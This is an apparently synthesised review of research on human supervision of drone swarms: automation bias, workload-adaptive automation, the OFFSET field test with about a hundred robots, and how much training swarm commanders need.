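Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, or missing what the machine fails to report. An operator might follow a wrong recommendation because it came from the planning software, or assume that a drone is healthy because no alert has sounded.

People are more likely to rely too much on software when it is more reliable. Gegoff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated swarm whose advice was right 70% or 90% of the time. With the more reliable advice, people accepted more good recommendations, but they also accepted more without verifying them and followed bad ones more often. Transparency improved accuracy overall but didn't change this effect.

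In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people using a high-transparency display rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable software and 65% from the more reliable software. With medium transparency, reliability made no significant difference. One possible explanation is that a detailed display looks trustworthy enough for people to stop reading it, but the researchers didn't record where people looked, so they couldn't tell whether participants had ignored the extra information or misunderstood it.

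Trusting the software when it gives no alert is a reasonable use of the operator's time, not laziness, even though it guarantees that some faults go unnoticed. In the example with 108 alerts, the software gives no alert in the other 892 checks, and only one of those involves a faulty drone. If the operator spent five seconds on each, finding that fault would take up to 74 minutes. Telling operators to be more vigilant doesn't shorten that time. A second, independent check on position would help more, because it could find faults that the first check missed, without using the operator's time.

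It is less clear how bias develops over a long shift with many vehicles. In classic vigilance research, people watch for a rare signal. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, point out that an operator of several drones also has to switch between subtasks with help from software. Their simulation, with 131 participants, therefore varied the software's reliability and tested the effect of time spent on the task. Short experiments with one decision at a time, like the one with the recommended vehicles, omit this part of the job.

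### Software that takes over when the operator is busy

Adaptive automation changes how much the software does according to how busy the operator seems. Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, describe a system that makes this decision using sensor measurements of heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Every five seconds, neural networks use the last 30 seconds of data to estimate several kinds of workload. Another network uses the three latest sets of estimates to predict how well the operator will perform one minute later, on a scale from 0 to 1.

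If the prediction falls below 0.70, or three estimates in a row indicate overload, the software takes over every task the person isn't working on. It returns the tasks if the prediction rises above 0.85 or three estimates in a row indicate underload. Requiring three estimates prevents the software from switching on and off with every small change. Frequent switching can add to workload, because the person has to work out the state of each task again.

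The system can also change how it communicates, for example by using a sound when the operator has too much to look at, or by letting the operator answer a radio request by speaking instead of using a mouse.

Heard and colleagues tested the system with 18 people, using a NASA simulation of aircraft tasks rather than a swarm. The participants walked between four screens to keep a target centred, reset warning lights and gauges, balance fuel tanks and answer radio requests. Ten had no help from the system, and the other eight each used two versions of it, one in each half of the session. The table shows the results from periods of overload.

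| Average result under overload | No adaptation | Software takes over tasks | Communication changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings reset within 15 seconds | 60% | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| Time to reset a warning (seconds) | 6.25 | 4.52 | 5.83 | 5.68 |
| Time to answer a radio request (seconds) | 9.83 | 5.12 | 4.36 | 3.46 |
| Time with fuel levels in range | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |

The rise from 60% to 85% is the best sign that adaptive automation can help people deal with more faults, though the software may have reset some of the warnings itself. The faster radio answers are much weaker evidence, because the system counted any spoken reply as correct without checking whether the person had named the right radio and frequency.

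People rated their workload during overload lower with the system, at 15.2 compared with 18.7 on a scale from 6 to 30, but their ratings of the whole session were almost identical. The combined version kept the fuel in range less often than no adaptation did. Only eight people used the system, so that could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that two helpful features will help more together.

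The greater concern for swarms is that the operator stops seeing some information. SAHRTA takes over the tasks that the person isn't working on, which are also the ones the person knows least about. Icons on each screen normally turned red when a task needed attention. When the system estimated that the person was visually overloaded, it reduced clutter by greying out the icons for tasks it had not automated. It could also delay a sound by five seconds if the person was speaking or listening. These choices are sensible for a fuel gauge, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 50 metres during a five-second delay.

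While the operator is busy with a crashed drone, software might flag the one above the street. An adaptive system might take over this second problem, find that the drone's reported position matches its route, and close the alert. By the time the operator had dealt with the crash, the screen would show nothing unusual, and the operator would have been left out of the one decision that needed a person to look at the camera picture.

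Help may also arrive after a short emergency has ended. The workload estimates use 30 seconds of data, and three in a row must indicate overload before help is triggered, unless the performance prediction triggers it sooner. Checking less often would make the delay worse. Heard and colleagues point out that a system that reconsidered every five minutes could leave someone overloaded for up to five minutes.

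A safer design would choose which tasks to automate based on the harm a mistake could do as well as how busy the operator is. Software could take over routine work, such as assigning drones to the next building, and still send the operator any alert about a drone near people. It would also need to list what it did, so that the operator could reopen an alert it had wrongly closed. Alternatively, the software could leave decisions to the operator and only warn them about particular threats, as in *Dynamic Operator Overload*.

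## The field test with a hundred robots

The workload software behind SAHRTA also produced the main evidence on commanding about a hundred robots outdoors. Adams, who helped develop the software, used it at the last OFFSET exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, to measure the workload of the two swarm commanders on the team led by Raytheon BBN. The study's title asks whether a single human can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different kinds, and Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" in their opening lines. Their evidence for that answer is strong for launching the robots but much weaker for overseeing them.

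### What the swarm had to do

DARPA put printed square codes on walls, flat surfaces and boxes around the town. The codes stood for what a real force might find there, such as civilians, enemy fighters, explosives and coded intelligence. Some also communicated by Bluetooth, so an "enemy" could disable a vehicle that came within range, unless a vehicle with the right equipment disabled the enemy first. A few enemies took several vehicles at once to disable.

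In the three phases of a typical mission, the swarm surveyed the buildings for clues, used them to find a high-value target, and secured the target. A disabled drone flew back and landed by itself. A disabled ground robot drove to a "medic" if the swarm had already located one, and otherwise returned to the launch area.

The vehicles were small commercial models that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. They communicated over a mobile-phone (LTE) network with a base station in the town, and lost contact whenever a building blocked the signal.

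The printed codes made the commander's job easier than a real search would be. The vehicles' software could recognise the codes, and the interface showed only the most relevant finds, so nobody had to look through pictures, the task that grows with every added drone. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more recognition errors might raise the commander's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the vehicles often lost contact.

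### The plan and the virtual town

Before a mission, the team wrote a plan as a tree of tactics and refined it in a simulator. Some tactics began immediately, some began when an earlier tactic finished, and others waited for a signal from the commander. Each region of the town typically had its own signal, which reduced the risk of drones colliding on their way out or back.

Commanders could not change the structure of a plan during a mission, and they responded to surprises by ordering additional tactics. One commander said that launching a plan took little work but caused a great deal of anxiety, because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences.

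Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023), in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, describe the virtual-reality display that the commanders used. As far as they know, it was the first of its kind to control more than 100 real vehicles outside a laboratory. Each commander wore a headset and held a controller in each hand. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, like a sand table, that the commander could turn, enlarge or drag.

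Vehicles working on the same tactic appeared in the same shade. Pointing at one brought up an icon showing its equipment, battery level, current task and whether its position reports were up to date. A ring around each known enemy marked the range at which it could disable a vehicle. Panels at the commander's sides listed the current tactics and hazards, and a synthetic voice announced failed tactics.

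To assign vehicles to a tactic, the commander could name each one, name a labelled group, or leave the choice to automatic allocation. Naming each vehicle gave the most control but took the longest.

According to Walker and colleagues, the best way to divide attention changed during a mission. Early on, when many drones were flying large surveys, it could help to leave the swarm alone until it had settled. Later, the commander often had to look after individual robots. They also saw single failures put significant stress on the operator and take up their attention, although robustness to such failures is supposed to be an advantage of swarms.

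### The people involved

Both commanders were developers of the system and had been on the project since October 2017. They used the interface for three to eight hours a week on average. During the exercise, they worked in a cold second-floor room with no view of the swarm. They could hear the drones take off and return, but could not hear the ground robots.

The support crew also included the experimenter, who sat at the commander's table with a copy of the display. The experimenter collected data and relayed radio messages to and from the commander.

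The other OFFSET team split the commander's job into two roles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a "swarm commander", who sets objectives and turns them into a plan, and a "swarm operator", who turns the plan into tactics. Three other roles cover the health of the swarm, field operations and field support. In *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021), Timothy Chung, who managed OFFSET for DARPA, described a similar arrangement in which one operator worked alongside a swarm commander.

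The Raytheon team completed twenty shifts at Fort Campbell, and the study has workload data from twelve of them. Four of those twelve took place in a hotel conference room on 11 November, when rain forced the team to use only simulated vehicles. The other eight were in the town. The team worked seven days a week and spent an average of 13.5 hours a day there.

### How the software estimated workload

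As in SAHRTA, the software used a separate neural network for each component of workload it could measure. The commanders wore a chest strap and a microphone, and a noise meter stood on the table. Every five seconds, the software combined the five components, weighted equally, into an estimate of overall workload.

A score of 25 or below counted as underload and 60 or above as overload. Adams's group had set both thresholds in earlier laboratory work, in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft. The neural networks also came from that work, because the exercise was too unpredictable for the researchers to train new ones.

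Several of the measurements were incomplete.

| Component | Measurements used | Problem at Fort Campbell |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Heart rate, variation in heart rate, variation in noise | Most noise readings were missing |
| Hearing | Variation in noise | Most noise readings were missing |
| Speaking | Speech rate, pitch, loudness, whether the person was speaking | Missing in six of the twelve shifts |
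| Physical effort | Heart rate, breathing, posture | Stress appears to have raised the estimates |
| Seeing | None | Missing in every shift |

The commanders couldn't wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers took an average value for visual workload from a model of the single-aircraft task. They did the same for speech where the recordings were missing. They then put the total on a scale from 0 to 100:

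overall workload = 100 × (measured components + filled-in components)/70.4

where 70.4 is the highest total in the model. To see how much the filled-in part can matter, suppose the measured components add up to 31 and the average visual value is 10. The score is 58, which counts as normal. If the commander's true visual workload at that moment was 13, the score should have been 62.5, which is overload.

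Filling in an average for the missing components was reasonable, because leaving them out would have made every score too low. But the visual component then could not rise when the commander had more vehicles to follow. This is a serious gap in a study of swarm size, since Adams and colleagues expect vision to be a primary contributor to a commander's workload.

The noise meter repeatedly stopped recording because of a factory setting. Five shifts had some good readings, which made up 21.9% of their data points. The researchers replaced the missing readings with random draws from a bell curve around the average of the good ones, about 61 decibels. These substitutes had a realistic spread but could not show whether the room was noisy at a particular moment. The substitutes affected the estimates of workload from thinking as well as from hearing.

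The estimates were also sometimes too high. On 16 November, estimated physical effort twice rose above 60 when the commander was not moving enough to justify it. Adams and colleagues attribute this to stress and fatigue, which can raise heart and breathing rates.

The study found no underload, but this is weak evidence because the filled-in values added a fixed amount to every score, however little the commander was doing. The lowest score in any shift was 28.7, just above the underload threshold.

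### How often the commanders were overloaded

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in overload. The paper gives the figure as 3.2% in one place and 3.19% in another. The 3.19% appears to come from dividing by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total. At five seconds per estimate, the overload adds up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours.

According to the abstract, the estimates nevertheless crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both can be true if each crossing was brief. A commander whose score exceeded 60 for ten seconds every five minutes would cross the threshold twelve times an hour but be in overload only 3.3% of the time. Adams gave a similar explanation in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, saying that overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time".

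Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and its share varied widely. The vehicle counts in the table come from the briefings before each shift and were often higher than the number launched.

| Shift | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 (hotel) | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 (hotel) | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 16:30 (hotel) | 0 | 26 | 0% |
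| 11 November, 18:00 (hotel) | 0 | Up to 93 | 0% |
| 12 November | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13 November | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14 November | Up to 93 | Up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Up to 118 | Up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30 (two commanders, one measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

The number of vehicles did not predict overload in this test. The highest share of overload came from a hotel shift with 26 simulated vehicles, but in the next shift the other commander had the same number and no overload. The two people may have had different tasks, and the same heart rate can mean different things in different people. The shares are therefore a poor guide to how workload grows with swarm size.

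The overall figure of 3.1% is also sensitive to small errors in the scores, which averaged 46.6. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the true share of overload scores would be about 12% if every score was five points too low, and about 0.5% if every score was five points too high. An error of that size is quite possible, given how much of the data the researchers had to fill in.

About every ten minutes, the experimenter also asked the commanders to rate their workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7. Converted to a scale of 100, their overall workload ratings averaged 33, well below the software's estimates. The ratings missed some of the worst moments. During the 17 November shift, the experimenter was distracted and skipped a planned question when the estimated workload was high, and happened not to ask any questions while drones were dropping out of the air.

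### 16 November: the busiest launch

On 16 November, invited visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift. The team wanted to launch every working vehicle immediately and keep as many moving as possible. Commander 2 was in charge and rated their own stress at 7 out of 7 shortly before the start.

The first volley of the plan consisted of eight tactics, each of which sent out several vehicles, and many of the vehicles then blocked one another. A commander would normally wait for the vehicles to clear the blockages themselves. With visitors watching, Commander 2 instead started ordering tactics early to clear the blockages and send out more vehicles, and the commander's estimated workload reached overload within the first five minutes.

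The highest score of the shift, 70.2, came at 10:07, when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still stuck over the launch area and whether those coming back had finished their surveys or met an enemy. Giving orders also took effort, especially between 10:19 and 10:20, when the commander issued fourteen tactics. Adams said in the Oregon State University interview that workload typically rose while a commander prepared a tactic and fell once the order had gone out, and that launching a mission plan hardly changed it.

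| | First 35 minutes | Rest of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Workload estimates | 432 | 1,216 |
| Estimates in overload | 70 (16.2%) | 57 (4.7%) |
| Average score | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| Longest unbroken overload | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 3 minutes 35 seconds |

Overload became less common after the first 35 minutes, even though the team then added 30 simulated vehicles to the 91 real ones. This doesn't show that the extra vehicles were easy to command, because by then the visitors had gone and enemies had disabled many of the real vehicles. The simulated vehicles also never blocked one another.

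At 10:43, during the longest spell of overload, Commander 2 was trying to establish the swarm's status, and the software estimated the commander's workload at 60.6. The commander rated it at 39, the second-lowest of the thirteen ratings in that shift. The software may have counted stress as physical effort, or the commander may have been too absorbed to judge their workload well. The rest of the data doesn't show which figure was more accurate.

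### 17 November: thirty simulated vehicles and a failing network

According to the following day's briefing, 118 real vehicles would take part, but the LTE network kept failing for the first hour and a half. Every time the team restarted the network, they also had to restart all the vehicles and the software that relayed the commander's orders.

At 12:38, Commander 2 sent up two drones to test the wind. The tactic didn't appear on the display, and the commander went into overload while fixing the problem. The team then switched to 30 simulated vehicles. Between 12:44 and 12:48, the commander stayed in overload for four minutes and fifteen seconds while creating tactics and trying to issue them through a faulty system. This was the longest spell of overload in the study and made up about two-thirds of the shift's total.

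Half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out tactics at once, this time without system faults. Workload rose while the commander was giving the orders but generally stayed in the normal range. It was lower than it had been earlier in the shift, with 30 vehicles and system faults.

The comparison is limited because simulated vehicles carried out their orders automatically and didn't crash. When the team went back to real vehicles at 13:31, the wind brought down some of the older drones and workload rose again. Later in the shift, several ground robots failed to respond as expected. The commander had to check whether each had received its order and was carrying it out, while talking to the team leader, and briefly went back into overload.

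These incidents fit the earlier calculation that a few unreliable robots can be more work than many reliable ones. The commander also had to repair the system used to command the robots, which is work that fan-out formulas leave out. A planner who counted only vehicle faults would have predicted a light workload for the shift.

### What the commanders said afterwards

In the interview, Adams said the commanders answered no when she asked whether they ever felt unable to continue. Their comments in the paper indicate more strain. Asked about shifts in which overload had prevented sustained effort or performance, Commander 1 described feeling "red lined" when automatic allocation was too unreliable to use and every vehicle had to be chosen by hand. Commander 2 did not recall reaching that point, but reported physical fatigue towards the end of shifts longer than three hours.

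In one example from Commander 1, the allocation software would assign real and simulated drones to the same tactic. The commander had to pick out only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety spotters. Adams and colleagues link this kind of work to the 13 November shift, in which only 2.2% of the estimates were in overload, so a shift with little overload can evidently still include some very demanding minutes.

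In Commander 1's other example, position reports arrived at least half a minute late. The team kept giving orders although everyone knew the display was wrong, which the commander called "flying blind". In half a minute, a drone moving at 10 metres per second travels 300 metres, most of the length of the town. The commander could still launch vehicles, but didn't know exactly where they were and had little chance of stopping one in time.

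Both commanders also found that talking to colleagues added to their workload, particularly when someone switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new orders. A support crew can take work away from the commander, but the commander then has to spend some effort talking to them.

On 18 November, the two commanders shared the swarm by dividing their half of the town into west and east. Commander 1 found the job easier this way, and the software that measured Commander 1's workload showed no overload. Commander 2 found it harder because they had to talk more and because it was sometimes unclear whose order had caused something near the boundary. No workload data exist for Commander 2 in that shift, so the finding of no overload applies only to Commander 1.

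### How far the "Yes!" goes

Two people showed that one commander, with a prepared plan and a supporting crew, can launch a mixed swarm of dozens of real vehicles and give it useful orders for a couple of hours. One good example is enough to establish that this is possible. No laboratory study comes close to this achievement in scale or realism.

The total of 103 on 16 November is the number of different vehicles used over the whole shift, including simulated ones. They were not necessarily all working at once, although Adams spoke in the interview of more than a hundred vehicles deployed "simultaneously". The clearest case of more than 100 vehicles working at once under one commander is the simulated swarm of 17 November.

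C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* (2022) and Unmanned Systems Technology's *Drone Swarm Control Solution Demonstrated in DARPA Field Exercise* (2022) reported a higher figure, saying that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones. No shift listed in the study has those numbers. The closest had 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles and two commanders, who launched 110 different vehicles between them. The press figure may describe one of the shifts the study does not list, but nothing in the study supports it.

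The choice of commanders also limits the result. Unmanned Systems Technology described the system as needing "minimal training", but the people Adams measured had spent four years developing it. They knew its faults and could repair some of them during a mission. Using team members made sense because the equipment was experimental and mistakes could be dangerous. The researchers also belonged to the team that built the system, and two of them worked for SIFT, the company that designed the interface. Their involvement is a reason to want an outside test, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

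The study also had no comparison group of other operators attempting the same missions, and the commanders did not repeat a mission with 25, 50 and 100 vehicles. The size of the swarm changed from shift to shift, but so did the plan, the weather, the enemies and the state of the network. The study can show that workload was usually below a threshold, but not how much of the workload came from the number of vehicles.

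The study's largest gap is that it measured the commanders' workload but not how well they oversaw the vehicles. A commander's workload can be comfortable because the display is good and the vehicles are reliable, or because the commander hasn't noticed that ten drones are in trouble. Adams and colleagues did not pause the mission to ask where the vehicles were, or record what share of the faults the commanders noticed and how quickly. They state that the commanders completed their missions successfully, but do not give a score for each shift. So "supervise" in the paper's title means something close to "deploy and direct without prolonged overload".

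A stronger test would run the same mission with swarms of several sizes and several outside operators, and plant faults that the software does not report. The researchers could then count how many faults each operator found and how many they corrected in time. Most of the vehicles would probably have to be simulated because of cost and safety.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the field study. Hunt and colleagues cite it in their 2026 paper, but their own experiment used video clips. The OFFSET teams did plan to let outsiders try the technology. A DARPA contractor told Steinquest that a soldier, rather than one of the engineers, would command the swarm at the next Army experiment.

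## How much training an operator needs

A soldier who takes over a swarm from the engineers who built it must learn four skills: flying one vehicle, ordering a group task, recognising when the automation is wrong, and recovering from faults. With a good interface, ordering a group task may take only minutes to learn, but learning it quickly is little evidence that the soldier could recognise or recover from a fault.

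An operator could need to fly a single vehicle in an emergency, even if group orders make this unnecessary the rest of the time. In the earlier example, the reported position of the drone above the street is 40 metres off. The operator only has to pick a building and a tactic to order a survey, but to recognise the fault they have to suspect that the map is wrong, and to recover from it they may have to fly the drone home by its camera.

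In ordinary practice, trainees use some of these skills far more than others. Suppose this fault occurs once in 1,000 flights, and a trainee completes ten missions, each with sixty flights and twelve group orders. The trainee gives 120 group orders but has a 55% chance of never encountering the fault. Instructors who want trainees to practise handling it have to introduce it deliberately.

### What "minimal" training meant in OFFSET

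Adams and colleagues write that commanding their swarm is complex enough to require "a minimal level of training". In context, this means at least some training, not that a little is enough. Earlier in the paper, they state that commanders need training in both deploying the swarm and using the interface.

The paper reports that many people with little or no training used the virtual-reality interface "with no ill effects". This remark is about motion sickness, and training can reveal who is prone to it in a headset. These people commanded simulated vehicles, and the paper reports no scores for them, so the remark is some evidence that the headset didn't make them ill, not that they could command a swarm.

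The study's two commanders had considerable training. Their weekly use of the interface adds up to about 150 to 400 hours a year.

### Training in experiments with several vehicles

Laboratory participants usually get far less training. In the online study of changing swarm size, Hunt and colleagues gave people a five-minute video and a short practice tutorial. To continue, participants had to get at least three of seven practice answers right and vary their workload ratings. These requirements mainly checked that people were paying attention.

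*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes an experiment in which 22 people monitored a drone swarm after ten minutes of theory and twenty of practice. The system was experimental and had no expert operators, so the researchers chose young men with the same scientific diploma and good video-game experience, who they thought could represent future operators. During practice, the participants received frequent reminders of the strategies they were supposed to use.

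In *Development of a Swarm UAV Simulator Integrating Realistic Motion Control Models* (2017), fifteen students new to drone simulators signed up for 45-minute sessions. Each session included paperwork, a demonstration of the controls and a search-and-rescue task.

The table sets the first two of these experiments beside two from earlier sections, the FleetScape inspections and the OFFSET field test.

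| Task | Training or experience | Participants | Vehicles | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a drone that vanished from a clip | 5-minute video and a short tutorial | Adults recruited online | 4 to 24 | Less accurate after the swarm grew by eight or more |
| Monitoring a drone swarm | 10 minutes of theory, 20 of practice | 22 young men who played video games | One swarm | No experts to compare them with |
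| Inspecting buildings (FleetScape) | Previous flying experience | Six drone pilots | 5, 10 or 15 | Knowledge of drone status fell from 0.86 to 0.61 as fleets grew |
| Searching a town (OFFSET) | Four years on the project | Two developers | About 100, real and simulated | Completed missions, but no count of the faults they noticed |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show how performance rises with training. But the FleetScape pilots, who already knew how to fly drones, still lost track of their drones' status when they had ten or more.

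Studies that follow people over repeated attempts find improvement, mostly in steering. In *Personalized Human-Swarm Interaction through Hand Motion* (2021), participants steered a drone swarm along a course five times with hand movements and five times with a remote controller. Their times fell by 13.1% on average with hand movements and 7.0% with the controller. At first they were faster and had fewer collisions with the controller, but with practice their accuracy using hand movements became comparable, so a designer who tested only beginners would have underrated the hand interface.

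In the online games of *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, completion times also fell as people played more. But a third of the participants played only once, and those who kept playing may have been the ones who found the games easiest. The researchers recorded times only for successful games, so it's unclear from the times whether players failed less often.

Hunt and colleagues claim in their 2023 search-and-rescue demonstration that "even untrained users" can improve a swarm's performance. By default, the demonstration includes five simulated drones and twelve possible casualties. As a drone approaches a target, its picture becomes clearer, and the user can save the drone a journey by deciding early whether the target is a real casualty. A newcomer could plausibly help in this way, because people can recognise an injured person without knowing about drones.

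The score in this demonstration is the number of classifications per minute multiplied by their accuracy. Someone who makes six a minute with 90% accuracy scores 5.4, while someone who makes eight with 70% accuracy scores 5.6 despite making four times as many mistakes. Such a score can show that a beginner speeds up the search, but it is a poor measure of whether they would catch the swarm's errors.

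### Does learning to fly make a better supervisor?

Military pilots have traditionally learned to fly by hand before learning to supervise an automated aircraft. Researchers at Duke University have tested whether the manual training is still useful, and the results support it less than one might expect.

*The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements* (Cummings, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which operators carried out drone searches with different amounts of automation. Operators searched the images themselves at the lowest level, while at the highest, software proposed a target and was occasionally wrong. Some participants skipped "skill-based" training, which covers the lower-level parts of the job.

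Skill-based training made no difference to search time. But among novices using the automated search, those with skill-based training misclassified more targets, which the researchers interpret as a sign of automation bias. Perhaps the extra practice made novices more confident in the system without teaching them when it fails. More experienced operators made significantly fewer mistakes when the software was wrong. Experience may have taught them to catch errors, although they may also differ from novices in other ways. Instructors who assessed trainees only by search time would have missed these differences in accuracy.

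Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, in *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, compared people trained only in supervisory control with people also trained in an enhanced form of teleoperation. The second group was worse at choosing the right control action at the right time. A Duke master's thesis, *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy*, concludes that additional training could degrade existing skills, after one of its groups did unexpectedly badly. The thesis lists "mode confusion" among its subjects, which means losing track of which control mode is active. A person who has learned two modes has more opportunity to confuse them. The two works may describe some of the same participants, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

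Manual training might still help in an emergency. Duke University's *Experimental Overview* describes a planned study in which each of 36 participants will fly one drone through a damaged nuclear plant to read a control panel, then hear an explosion and find that they can't return by the same route. It predicts that people with both manual and supervisory training will do no better than those with supervisory training alone in normal conditions, but better after the explosion.

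However, the comparison is flawed because the group with only supervisory training would skip the module on emergency handling, one of six in the plan. If this group recovered badly, the cause could be the lack of emergency training rather than the lack of joystick practice. A fairer test would give every group the same amount of time on emergency training.

It is probably best to teach swarm commanders group control first, and then enough manual flying to rescue a single drone. They would also need practice in deciding when to switch to manual control, since flying one drone by hand means neglecting the rest of the swarm.

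### What military drone courses teach

The US Army is quickly expanding its drone training. Military Times' *As the US Army adds drones to formations* (2026) describes a training centre at Fort Stewart, Georgia, that began operating in March 2026. Soldiers start with airspace rules and flight controls, then spend 40 to 50 hours flying virtual drones before they handle a real one. In the simulator, they fly through windows, cope with poor video and practise attacks. A 60-seat trainer also puts their drones into a shared simulated battle with artillery and armoured vehicles.

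Outdoors, students practise basic manoeuvres, plan reconnaissance flights, fly timed obstacle courses and fly in woods, where they can't see the drone. One student who had finished the simulator stage and bought his own drone to practise with told Military Times he was "nowhere near proficient". So 40 to 50 hours apparently isn't enough to become proficient with even one drone.

According to Military Times' *Ukraine is reshaping the armored battlefield* (2026), a cavalry scout at the same base learned on a commercial simulator sold through a gaming platform, without attending a formal drone school.

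Other courses last between ten days and fifteen weeks. *Drones up* (Bedwell, 2026) and *Georgia National Guard train troops to fly small quadcopter drones* (Fletcher, 2026) describe two run by the National Guard. *Expanding battlefield capabilities with FPV drone technology* (Noonan, 2026) describes one that airmen took with an Army division. FPV stands for first-person view, in which the pilot steers using the drone's own camera. *USAMPS tailors new advanced UAS operator training to meet MP-specific warfighting demands* (EIN Presswire) covers an advanced course for military police. *Media Roundtable with Col. Nicholas Ryan* (Wright, 2026), an Army press briefing, covers a course in using drones as weapons. The longest course, described in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026), is for the Army's new drone specialists.

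| Course | Length | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania National Guard | 10 days | Operating small drones and using them tactically |
| Georgia National Guard | 12 days | Reconnaissance with a small quadcopter |
| Airmen with the 3rd Infantry Division | 2 weeks, 50 hours | Simulator, then live flights around urban obstacles and a practice strike |
| Military police, advanced | 2 weeks | Indoor flying, night flying and thermal cameras |
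| Army, advanced lethality | 3 weeks | Using drones as weapons and teaching others to do so |
| Army drone specialists | 15 weeks | Assembling, repairing and flying many types of drone, including against an opposing force |

All of these courses centre on piloting. The specialists' course also teaches some recovery skills, namely repairing drones and flying in contested environments. None of the published descriptions mentions giving orders to a swarm or practising how to catch a wrong recommendation from software. Marine Corps training has a similar emphasis. *Marine Corps Unveils Drone Training Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) lists six pilot courses and eight certifications, for attack-drone operators, payload specialists and instructors.

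Nobody seems to have published a curriculum for swarm command. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* describes the closest equivalent, a three-week experiment in England. Australian, American and British soldiers received areas to search and launched up to six drones at a time, a large step up from the two used in earlier exercises but still far fewer than a hundred. Software divided each area among the drones, which scanned it and sent back images. The experiment ended with assessed missions, but the account includes neither the results nor the hours of training.

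The Army is also short of ordinary drone pilots. By September 2026, it had fielded 10,000 small attack drones and was fielding another 30,000, enough to supply every squad. But Colonel Gregory Merkl, who directs the programme, said the squads still needed qualified pilots, according to Military Times' *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones* (2026). Every platoon, the next unit up, already had some drone capability.

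Estimates of how many operators are being trained differ widely. A former defence official quoted in Defense Daily's *Military Services Lag In Training Drone Operators, Former DIU Official Says* said the Army and the Marine Corps each trained "dozens" a year. Nieberg reported in August 2026 that the specialists' course alone had produced more than 250 graduates and was expected to have trained 770 people by the end of the year. The two figures may cover different courses or periods.

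Merkl was particularly concerned about jamming. MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* reports that he told reporters soldiers should face it in realistic training at their home bases, so that they don't first experience it in combat. Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators* adds his view that handling signal interference should become as routine as reading a map. Such training matters even more for a swarm, because jamming can cut off many drones at once.

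Combat experience may teach operators things that courses don't. Homeland Security News Wire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Ukrainian drone operators excelled against American units in a 2026 exercise in Germany. The article credits knowledge gained in four and a half years of war, which it says training in the United States can't replicate. But the two sides differed in more than experience, so the exercise can't show how many hours of training would close the gap.

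### How quickly the skills fade

At the press briefing published by Wright, Chief Warrant Officer Kevin Bearden said that drone skills are perishable and that the Army was still learning how often operators need practice. The problem is greatest for soldiers who fly drones only part of the time. Colonel Nicholas Ryan, who directs the Army's work on drones, said at the same briefing that the Army was coming to see the job as a dedicated assignment, because a soldier can't be both a squad rifleman and a drone operator.

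Swarm command skills would probably fade at different rates, because commanders use some of them regularly on the job. At one mission a week, the commander in the earlier example would give about 600 group orders a year but encounter the position fault only about three times. Refresher training would therefore help most if it concentrated on faults. It would also have to cover changes to the equipment. Nieberg found that instructors on the specialists' course were adjusting the material for every class, so even a graduate who remembered everything could be out of date within a year.

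### Testing whether the training is sufficient

A test of whether an operator has had enough training would have to include unexpected problems. The Army's first drone competition, the subject of the briefing, included a head-to-head race through an obstacle course and a task in which pairs of soldiers found and hit targets. It tested flying and teamwork, but Ryan said it left out jamming, which the Army hopes to add later.

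For a swarm commander, the problems could include the following.

| Problem | What to measure |
|---|---|
| One drone reports a plausible but wrong position | Whether the operator notices, how long it takes, and whether they pick the right drone |
| Software proposes a wrong target | The share of wrong proposals rejected, and the share of right ones accepted |
| Six of sixty drones lose their link | Whether the operator can say which six, and what each is likely to be doing |
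| Several faults occur together | Which one the operator handles first, and how many they correct in time |

The target test needs both measures because an operator who rejected every proposal would catch all the wrong ones but also reject all the correct ones. The time limit in the last row should depend on how soon each fault could hurt someone.

It is difficult to keep events unexpected in an experiment. Participants in the Duke plan know from the explosion that something has changed, so the plan tests recovery much better than recognition. In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, observers had to say after each video whether a fault had occurred. They therefore knew what to look for after the first video, whereas a commander three hours into a quiet shift has no such prompt.

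A test also needs to include many faults to give reliable results. The next table shows how often operators of different ability would catch every fault in a test, assuming all faults are equally hard to catch.

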